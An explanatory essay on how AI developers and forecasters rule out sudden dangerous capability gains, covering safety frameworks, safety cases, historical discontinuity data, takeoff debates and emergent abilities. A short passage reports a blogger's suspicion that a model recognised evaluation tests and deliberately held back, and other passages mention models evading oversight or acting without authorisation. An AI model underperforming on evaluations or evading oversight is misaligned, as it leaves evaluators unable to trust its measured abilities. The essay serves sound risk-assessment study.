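# How forecasters and evaluators rule out rapid dangerous capability gains in AI systems

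## What it means to rule out a sudden capability gain

Each generation of AI systems can do things the last could not. Some of these new abilities, such as making a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computers or automating AI research, could help cause severe harm. The companies that build these systems, and the forecasters and outside evaluators who study them, cannot guard against every possibility at once, so they decide which ones to set aside for now. Ruling something out means claiming that a capability, a jump in capability or a route to harm is unlikely enough to leave out of present precautions. They may base that claim on historical records, trend lines, economic models, expert forecasts or tests of the systems themselves.

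In early 2025, Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need its "ASL-3" protections, which guard against theft of the model and its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A few months later it released Claude Opus 4 with those protections, although it had not determined whether the model required them, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on the key tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the protections.

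Other developers make both kinds of statement. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI placed three models below its highest cybersecurity level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it wrote that it could not rule out that level for a later model, Astra. In October 2026, Google likewise could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching set levels for cyberattacks, dangerous biological information and evading human oversight, according to a passage from its safety report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

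A company's finding that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability triggers concrete measures. Proof of danger would be hard to get safely, since evaluators cannot let a model help someone make a weapon to see whether it works. Anthropic's policy instead puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is not dangerous. A model gets the stronger safeguards if it has reached a capability threshold or if the company has not yet determined that it is sufficiently far below one. Anthropic also says that by acting early it could test and refine the protections before it needed them.

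As models improve, test results more often leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous. A model that fails a biology quiz is unlikely to be much help to someone making a weapon, but one with full marks may be dangerous or may just be good at quizzes. Researchers interviewed for Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described models reaching top scores on one test after another. Developers then lose their simplest argument for release, which is that the model can't do the dangerous thing.

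### Four claims that sound alike

"We can rule it out" may mean that the current model lacks an ability, that the next model will lack it, that overall progress will not jump, or that a particular threat scenario will not occur. Evidence for one of these claims rarely supports the others.

Direct tests can show that the present model lacks an ability, provided the testers bring out the most it can do. A model that refuses to answer a question about viruses may still know the answer, so when SecureBio, an outside evaluator of biological risks, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026, it tested several variants, including one without any biological safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes "mixed changes" from earlier models and no distinct step up. Even this narrow claim is open to dispute, because OpenAI's own tests showed a slight decline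 on some biological tasks where another evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. That is a guess, but if it is right, the low scores are weak evidence that the model lacks the abilities tested.

Nobody can test the next model, so a claim about it is a forecast. It needs evidence on how much recent models have improved on the same tests, how much more training the developer plans, and how close the present model is to the level in question. OpenAI found in mid-2026 that no GPT-5.6 model reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to advance AI research. By November, as thezvi reports from the company's system card, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached it, while GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, had not. The earlier finding may have been correct about GPT-5.6,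 but it did not apply to the models that followed. Anthropic made this distinction when it cleared Sonnet 3.7, saying that models in the near future might well need further protections.

To claim that overall progress will not jump, a forecaster needs a measure with a record long enough to show how often it has jumped before, and some reason to think that the causes of progress will stay the same. But even if progress is steady, the next model can cross a threshold for dangerous capability. If the threshold is 100 points on some scale, the current model scores 90, and each new model scores 15 points higher than the last, the next model will cross the threshold with a score of 105.

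A threat scenario is a described path from an AI capability to serious harm, naming who or what acts and how the harm follows. To exclude one, an analyst has to show that at least one step would not happen, and that step need not be the capability. The model may have the skill, but nobody with access to it has the motive, or monitoring would stop the attempt. The same skill can also be part of several scenarios. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats one set of hacking abilities under two headings, criminals who use the model and the model taking unauthorised actions by itself, and calls for different safeguards for each. An analyst can also exclude only the scenarios that somebody has thought of. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states this assumption openly. Its argument about misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims, one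 of which is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient.

### Why different kinds of progress look equally sudden

A discontinuity is an advance much larger than past progress on the same measure would suggest. Forecasters measure its size by how many years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate. If a score has risen by 10 points a year for a decade and one new system raises it by 50, the discontinuity is about five years.

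Fast growth can look like a sudden gain even when it follows a steady trend. An ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. Someone who checks once a year and finds the model at an eighth of the dangerous level will find it at the dangerous level on the next check.

In other cases, a model has the ability from the day of release, but months pass before a user finds the prompt, software tools or small amount of further training that brings it out. Evaluators then record a sudden gain, although the released model has not changed.

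In all these cases the test results read "no, no, no, yes", and an observer cannot tell from them alone which case has occurred. The remedies differ, though. More frequent testing catches fast growth. Trying harder to elicit a model's abilities catches hidden ones, and it also shows that the earlier exclusion was already false when evaluators made it. Neither gives much warning of a true discontinuity, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand or leave a wide margin. Anthropic lists two of these possibilities as separate limitations of its risk assessment: models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

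Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the measure. With GPT-6.2, thezvi saw a "huge jump" on a test of speeding up the training of a small language model. But on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, he found it hard to say whether the same release was on trend or above it. Two forecasters could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether their forecasts were right if one had ruled out a jump in general capability and the other a jump in that research skill.

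### How companies put exclusions to use

The large developers have built such claims into standing policies called safety frameworks. Google DeepMind (2024) said that under its framework, it studies how a model could cause severe harm, identifies the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in that harm, and tests its models often enough to have warning before they reach that level. A model that reaches it requires a mitigation plan. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model at the High level before releasing it, and a model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. A framework covers all of a company's advanced models, whereas a safety case covers one system. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence,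 that a system is safe enough in a given setting, and they presume the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing. The developer states what it must show, the scope of the argument and what supports it. It must also defend the framework, since "the model is below every threshold" proves safety only if models below those thresholds are safe. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had begun to use safety cases.

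Even a claim about the present model needs an expiry date. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for one year of expected gains from better prompting and software around the model, plus a set amount of extra training. Once those allowances run out, the developer has to write a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues also cite critics from other industries, who warn that safety cases can give false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write or review.

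### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a safety case concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%. That figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who were writing about physics experiments and other remote dangers to humanity, put the point as an identity from probability theory:

P(event) = P(event | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(event | argument unsound) × P(argument unsound)

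Suppose evaluators put the risk of an event at 0.1%, are 95% confident in their argument, and think the event has a 10% chance if the argument is wrong. The total risk is then about 0.6%, six times the stated figure. Of this, 0.095% (0.1% × 0.95) comes from the case where the argument is right, and 0.5% (10% × 0.05) from the case where it is wrong. Halving the stated risk to 0.05% would lower the total only to about 0.55%, while halving the doubt about the argument, from 5% to 2.5%, would lower it to about 0.35%.

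The effect is larger for smaller probabilities. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader who thinks the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, should put the risk at just over one in a million. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is generous to the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. AI developers can face the same problem. The example safety case by Buhl and colleagues sets its limit at a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, the developer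 can meet that limit only by showing that the yearly risk would stay below one in ten thousand even if the argument is unsound.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model of the case, or its calculations. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones. For a capability test, the theory might be that success on written problems tracks success in a laboratory. The model of the case would be the choice of tasks and the assumed attacker, and the calculation would be the scoring. An evaluator who is 98% sure of each part, given that the earlier parts are right, is only about 94% sure that all three are right.

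When the stated risk is close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it pushes the total risk up because, as Ord and colleagues point out, almost any other value is higher. With a middling estimate, a flawed argument could as easily have overstated the risk as understated it. Ord and colleagues also answer the complaint that no argument can ever remove the doubt. A second, independent argument reduces it: if each of the two has a 5% chance of being unsound, both fail together only 0.25% of the time, and the total in the first example falls to about 0.12%. Two sets of tests that both assume the model is performing at its best may not be independent, because they can fail for the same reason.

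The hardest number to estimate is the chance of the event if the argument fails. It is a guess, as critics may point out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) draws a comparison with *Challenger*, the space shuttle that broke up in 1986, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. It adds that risk managers commonly use contested probabilities based on expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. Stating a more precise figure does not solve the problem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records a physicist's spoken estimate of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A figure that small adds effectively nothing to the total risk, and the rest comes from the chance that the reasoning is wrong.

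### False exclusions and false alarms

A false exclusion dismisses a real danger. Harm then occurs while safeguards are missing or too weak, and some of it is irreversible. A false alarm leads to safeguards against a danger that doesn't exist, which takes time and money and burdens users. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned that its extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

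How sure a developer must be to rule out a capability gain depends on how the cost of precautions compares with the damage from the harm. If precautions would prevent the harm, they are worth taking whenever its probability exceeds their cost divided by the damage. If the damage is 300 times the cost of the precautions, the break-even probability is about 0.33%. In the example above, a developer who trusts the stated 0.1% would skip the precautions, but one who arrives at 0.6% after allowing for a flawed argument would take them.

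Taken to its limit, this reasoning would let anyone forbid almost anything by describing a large enough disaster, an objection known as Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that we should consider who is raising the concern, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers the objection for AI risk in general, but it helps less with one narrow scenario among hundreds, whose estimated probability may really be tiny. "The argument could be wrong" applies equally to every scenario, so to single one out, an analyst needs a reason to think the harm would be fairly likely if the argument failed.

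False alarms are also hard to recognise afterwards, because a year without incidents under strong safeguards could mean either that the danger was absent or that the safeguards stopped it. Anthropic said it would keep testing Claude Opus 4 after release and might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

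## Historical records of sudden technological progress

A forecaster who wants to claim that AI will not leap ahead can start by asking how often other technologies have done so. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), by AI Impacts, a research project on how AI may develop, covers 38 trends in areas such as ship size, bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. It identifies ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate.

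### How AI Impacts measured a jump

The researchers first gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for steep graphs and, according to the magazine Discover, offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. For each suggestion they pursued, they looked for a measure with a historical record. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, that could be the pounds of cotton one person cleaned in a day. They dropped many suggestions for lack of data and avoided measures that nobody tries to improve, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

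AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* treats a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and leans towards exponential in doubtful cases. For every new data point, the researchers extrapolated the earlier trend, converted the gain into years of progress on that trend, and subtracted the years that had passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and is now at 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. It took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

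AI Impacts recorded every jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and called those of at least a hundred years "large". A researcher also judged by eye whether the new point broke clearly from a well-formed trend, and if so, labeled the jump "robust". A departure from a trend line drawn through sparse, scattered data is less surprising because the line itself is uncertain.

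The estimated size of a jump can depend heavily on the curve fitted to earlier progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But the sizes of Royal Navy ships fit a hyperbola better, one that rises towards infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early.

### Nuclear weapons as a worked case

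One measure of an explosive is its relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT needed to match a unit weight of it. Over about a thousand years, according to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 on this scale. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. In 1945 the atomic bomb "Fat Man" reached about 4,500. At the old pace, the step would have taken:

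log₂(4,500 ÷ 2) ≈ 11.1 doublings × 500 years ≈ 5,600 years

Using its more detailed data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that nuclear weapons represented around 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. Other ways of drawing the earlier trend still give more than 3,000 years.

The same bombs show no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Building one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole wartime programme is spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. This evidence is thin, and the prices for conventional explosives leave out the rest of the bomb, but it doesn't suggest a sudden improvement.

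One explanation, in AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, is that people search hardest for improvements on the measures they care about most and find many small ones, so those measures improve gradually, while other measures can improve suddenly. Armies also cared about explosive power per pound, though less than about cost.

### How rare the jumps were

Grace's announcement of the results mentions 37 trends at the start and 38 in its summary, the same total as on the project's main page. The ten events with large, robust jumps were:

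- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a superconductor discovered in 1987

Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust discontinuities. Five were clear breaks equal to between ten and a hundred years of progress, and in the other 48 the earlier trend was too unclear for the departure to be remarkable.

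Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts calls its results a "loose upper bound" on how common such jumps are in similar technologies, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain them. But 32% could also be an undercount, because they studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

The 32% figure is compatible with a low base rate because many of the trends run for centuries. Averaged across trends, the rate of large, robust jumps was about 0.1% a year, or roughly 1% in a decade. But counting by calendar year may understate the chance of a jump in a fast-moving field. About 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps, so if an AI measure sets five new records a year, the chance is about 7% a year. Neither conversion is obviously right, because records set close together may each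 represent less progress.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes the base rate of discontinuous progress as "extremely low". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks.) The group wrote it when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. By 2020, with far more data, Grace had concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

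### Sempere's estimate from a broader list

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about discontinuities. He read about each technology and judged that 19 had made a sudden jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He considered the jump big for 12 technologies, or 24% of the list.

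Sempere did not require his big jumps to meet AI Impacts' standard. He guessed that a closer study would confirm a third of them as large and robust, leaving four in 50 technologies, which he rounded to a 10% chance that a technology ever has such a jump. Technologies with a big jump took an average of 88 years to have it, counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginning, whichever was later. This suggests a yearly chance of about 1% for a technology that will have a jump at some point, and about 0.1% for one picked at random. The agreement with AI Impacts' rate is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on the choice of 1750 and the one-third guess.

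An AI Impacts researcher replied that the project's 32% was the success rate among trends that had already passed several rounds of screening. The researcher also compared the two lists and found that AI Impacts had investigated seven of the technologies Sempere considered likely cases of a big jump, and had confirmed three (about 42%) as large and robust. Using that share instead of Sempere's one third would raise his count from four technologies to about five, which hardly changes his estimate.

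The researcher's more serious objection was that the list mixes whole fields, such as robotics, with narrow technologies, such as condoms. Counting a field as a single technology inflates the rate of jumps. If a field contains 20 technologies and each has a 2% chance of a jump, the chance that at least one of them jumps is about 33%. Sempere checked this by splitting his list, and found big jumps in 24% of the broad items and 24% of the narrow ones. That is some evidence against the objection, although 12 big jumps are too few to reveal a moderate difference between the groups.

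For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity, with a 2% chance each year of it occurring if there is to be one. Multiplying these gives 0.6% a year, six times his general rate. He said he had not made the adjustment in a principled way and might change it substantially with more thought.

### Would a cruder version come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks progress will be gradual. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, he argues, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the world. This argument does not depend on counting historical cases. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, went through Christiano's argument line by line in a 2021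 exchange with him. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts an earlier round of the dispute, a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual AI revolution.

Yudkowsky accepts that there will be earlier versions, but denies that a system with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it was close to doing so but produced no useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not slightly slower versions of their successful airplane. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but they have made no progress toward reaching the Moon.

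Christiano thinks the comparison with chimpanzees is misleading. Evolution was not selecting for the ability to build spacecraft, so chimpanzees never became good at anything like it. AI developers will be trying to make useful systems, and usefulness should rise more steadily when people work on it directly. Yudkowsky answers that evolution still happened to produce a small design change that opened up many new abilities at once, so such changes must exist. He accuses Christiano of explaining away the one known case and then assuming again that progress is smooth by default.

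Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about where signs of an approaching change would appear. Yudkowsky mainly expects regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker AI from affecting the economy much, so that output grows normally until a powerful system abruptly ends the world. Christiano's test would then give no warning. Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go, as a break from the trend achieved with little new technology. In a further conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano replied that Yudkowsky overestimates the size of that jump. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, which fits Christiano's view of game-playing programs but doesn't settle the disagreement about Go.

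The history of flight partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 mph, and the fastest ocean liners averaged about the same by 1909. Aeroplanes then improved for years, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic. When one did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Cruder planes had existed before this jump, as Christiano would expect, but they had no effect on the record for the fastest crossing, as Yudkowsky would expect. Grace argues that someone watching the right trend could have predicted the similar jump that missiles produced in 1957. Rockets were gaining speed faster than planes, and a rocket that can cross an ocean has to travel far faster than any plane of the time.

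### Does the record apply to AI?

The base rate of sudden progress depends on which technologies AI is compared with. The AI Impacts study included two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in image recognition, which was very short. Two trends are too few to establish a base rate, and a wider reference class includes pyramids and bridges, which have little in common with software.

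Discontinuities were more common in trends that tracked desirable features of a product other than its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Sixteen of the 38 trends were of this kind, and they averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, including smaller and less robust ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Some dangerous AI abilities may be similar to these features. A company that trains a model to program well may also improve its ability to break into computers without intending to, and Christiano's argument for gradual progress is weakest for abilities that nobody is trying to improve.

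AI Impacts' scale also leaves out jumps that would matter for AI. If an ability doubles every four months, a sudden advance worth two years of progress would multiply it by 64, but AI Impacts would not record it as a discontinuity because its minimum is ten years. Measuring jumps in years makes it possible to compare technologies as different as bridges and explosives, but it is more useful for evaluators to measure them against the distance to a dangerous level.

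A sudden rise in spending can also produce a jump. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* describes how physicists mostly came to think nuclear weapons plausible from about 1939, and how the United States then spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP on them within a few years. When Sempere suggested that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity, critics replied that OpenAI had paid for a larger model on a known curve. One critic considered a secret trillion-dollar AI project at a time when the largest projects cost about $100 million. It would raise spending 10,000-fold, equivalent to slightly under four years of progress at the rate computing for AI was then growing. A jump produced by spending could be just as dangerous as one produced by a new idea, but forecasters can allow for it by watching budgets, whereas a new idea has no comparable warning sign.

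A smooth trend in one measure can also hide a jump in another. In a hypothetical example from AI Impacts' essay on AGI, guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so value for money would stay fairly steady while bullet speed jumped. This is a good reason to expect smooth economic trends, but if an attacker can afford the expensive gun, a forecast of harm should be based on bullet speed rather than value for money.

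Self-improvement is the hardest feature of AI to match with a historical case. AI that does AI research could speed up the development of its successors. The AI Impacts essay argues that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast and far enough to dominate events, so expecting this one to do so requires a strong reason. Yudkowsky answers that humans have never been able to read their own source code, copy themselves and experiment on the copies. If this difference matters, ordinary feedback loops are the wrong reference class, and a suitable one may not exist. Sempere acknowledged that his probabilities might hold only while humans do the research. Economic models can at least make the strength of the feedback loop explicit, unlike a count of past inventions.

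### The case for using the base rate anyway

Many of the reasons people give for expecting AI to be an exception apply to other technologies too. For example, a program is easy to copy once it is written, so one advanced AI system could quickly become millions. The AI Impacts essay points out that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to every computer in the world, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. If easy copying were enough to cause large discontinuities, the history of software would contain many of them. The same test rules out several other arguments, such as the idea that a simple invention must arrive in one big step.

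The base rate also shows how strong the remaining arguments need to be. Someone who starts from a 1% chance of a large, robust jump in the next decade needs evidence about 100 times more likely if one is coming than if it isn't to reach even odds. An account of how a jump might happen is rarely evidence that strong.

The historical record is less useful for deciding whether to take precautions. In the earlier example, precautions were worth taking if the probability of harm was above about 0.33%. Sempere's general rate of 0.1% a year is below that threshold even if every jump caused the harm. His rate for AI, 0.6% a year, would justify the precautions if slightly more than half of all jumps did. The decision therefore depends on a sixfold adjustment that Sempere described as unprincipled.

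A forecaster also should not keep applying the same low rate after a jump. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace cautions that this pattern was a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, one clear jump in an AI measure would be a reason to expect more fast progress and to reconsider any forecast that ruled out rapid gains by assuming the old rate.

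## Trend lines, scaling laws and abilities that appear abruptly

Forecasters can also extrapolate from past progress in AI rather than from the history of other technologies, such as ships and bridges. They plot past models' scores against time, fit a line, extend it, and treat any future score far above the line as implausible.

Suppose the best score on an index has risen by 15 points a year, record scores have varied around that trend with a standard deviation of two points, and the best model now scores 100. The forecaster expects a score of about 107.5 in six months. If the variation follows a bell curve, the chance of a score above 111.5 is about 2%, and the chance of reaching a dangerous level at 130 is negligible. These estimates assume that the causes of progress stay the same, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the trend will stop holding.

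A scaling law is a trend line with training effort in place of time. Developers measure the effort as compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, and the result as loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. A common form is:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

A typical scaling law is L = E + A/C^α, where L is the model's loss, C is the training compute, A and α are constants fitted to the data, and E is a floor that no amount of compute can remove. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that such curves have held across a more than ten-million-fold range of compute. Developers can therefore train cheap models to predict the loss of an expensive one fairly well, but predicting what it will be able to do is much harder.

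### Abilities that appeared only in large models

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples. On sums with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then clearly improved at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models improved similarly at about 10²³ FLOP. On exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

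Some techniques also worked only in large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning step by step, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with at least about 10²³ FLOP. An evaluator who tried it on a small model and saw no benefit would have learned little about whether it would help a large one.

Given one example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might explain the failure, and proposed trying a different design. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type, with about eight times as much compute, and it did better than chance. Anyone who had ruled out this ability for models of that type would have been wrong.

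The amount of compute needed for an ability to appear can also change. One team found that training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or fewer perform worse, and helped only at around 100 billion. Another team soon got similar behaviour from smaller models with a different design. A developer who treats a certain amount of compute as safe therefore has to revise that amount as training methods improve.

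### Does the scoring create the jump?

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that emergent abilities might be a mirage caused by the choice of score. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* summarises their argument that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match show sharp jumps, while underlying measures, such as the probability a model gives to each correct piece of the answer, improve smoothly.

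If a task requires 20 correct steps, and a model gets each step right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p²⁰.

| Success per step | Success on the 20-step task | Number of steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 |
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

When a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, an evaluator who scores individual steps records a gain of nine points, compared with 70 points for one who scores only finished tasks.

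Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. For six of the emergent tasks, they found that loss improved in small models whose scores were still close to chance. They thought that harsh scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an answer. But such tasks can also hide progress. A model that raises its probability for the right answer from 10% to 30% gets no credit if it gives a wrong answer 40%. They also objected that they could not tell from the smooth improvement in loss at what scale the jump would come, and this objection is harder to answer.

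Even when all-or-nothing scoring fully explains a jump in scores, the jump reflects a real increase in danger if the harm requires completing the whole task. An attacker who needs 20 steps to break into a power company's network fails if they complete only 19. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore the right measure for this attack, and a model that improves from 90% to 99% per step becomes about seven times as likely to complete all 20. Measuring each step gives evaluators some warning of this change but does not make it smaller.

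The danger may also begin earlier than the table suggests, because attackers can retry or get human help. At 12% per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 73% chance of at least one success. A human helper who catches half of the model's errors raises the chance on a single attempt from 12% to 36%. Retrying doesn't help if one failure alerts the defenders and ends the attack, so an evaluator needs to know what happens after a failure in the threat scenario before choosing a score.

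Steps are rarely independent, so the formula can predict too low or too high a success rate. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes does better than predicted. A model that succeeds 99.9% of the time on 19 steps and never on the remaining one averages about 95% but cannot finish the task. If its next version learns that step, the average rises by about five points and the success rate on the whole task goes from zero to nearly 100%. Evaluators who want warning of such a jump need the score for the hardest step as well as the average.

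### Forecasting from models that score zero

Researchers still disagree about what counts as an emergent ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models (2025)*, a survey, leaves open whether an ability is emergent if it looks abrupt on a pass-or-fail score but smooth on a finer one. *Large Language Models and Emergence (2025)* notes that some researchers use the word for any ability that developers did not explicitly train for, even if it appeared gradually. It also mentions a rival explanation for the jumps, that larger models have simply become better at following instructions and learning from examples in the prompt. If so, many apparently separate abilities could appear together because they depend on the same improvement.

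Forecasters don't need to settle the definition if they can predict a large model's score from the scores of small ones. But if the small models all score zero, there is no trend to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by making the test easier in measured steps. One method puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. Another includes the whole solution but hides a random share of its words. A third combines the tested model's predictions with those of a stronger "teacher" model at each word. In each method, a number H sets the amount of help, and H = 0 is the original test.

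Scores rose smoothly as the hints increased, even for models that scored near zero without help. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one family of models stayed close to zero until about 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model with at least about 10¹⁹ FLOP scored above 7%. This gave the researchers usable data from models with a thousandth of the compute.

They then fitted one curve to all the models and hint levels together. In its simplest form, the curve is:

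accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

Here C is the logarithm of compute, the βs are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. In this equation, a hint can substitute for compute. If showing half the solution helps a small model as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, the small model's score with that hint indicates how a model with a hundred times the compute would score without one. To make a forecast, the researchers entered the large model's compute and set H to zero. Their full version adds a lower limit, so that accuracy can stay flat before it rises, and an upper limit below 100%.

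Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the teacher method to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. The forecast was within three percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the target's compute reduced the error only to 12 points. Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

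This is good evidence that evaluators can predict some apparently abrupt gains, but it comes from mathematics and exam questions, and from existing models, so the researchers could check each forecast at once. The method also needs worked solutions or a strong teacher. For a long cyberattack, evaluators could perhaps write a solution and reveal it gradually, but van Adrichem and colleagues only suggest applying hints to such long tasks. Evaluators also can't write hints for a test nobody has thought of, so ruling out a gain on one test gives them no forecast for abilities missing from the test set.

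### Why one measure can stay on trend while another leaps

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). (Anthropic computes its own version, called AECI.) The best ECI score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the pace since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, and a later update puts it at 14. From GPT-5 to Astra, the score rose at about 16 points a year, close to both estimates, so a forecaster who in the summer of 2025 ruled out a jump in ECI has been right so far.

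A forecaster who relied on the trend as of early 2024 would have done worse. The pace since April 2024 is about 90% faster than before, so the old rate was roughly eight points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-4 gives about 154 for September 2026, 13 points below the actual score. That gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the old rate, but it built up over many releases. Epoch AI notes that the faster pace began at about the same time as the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

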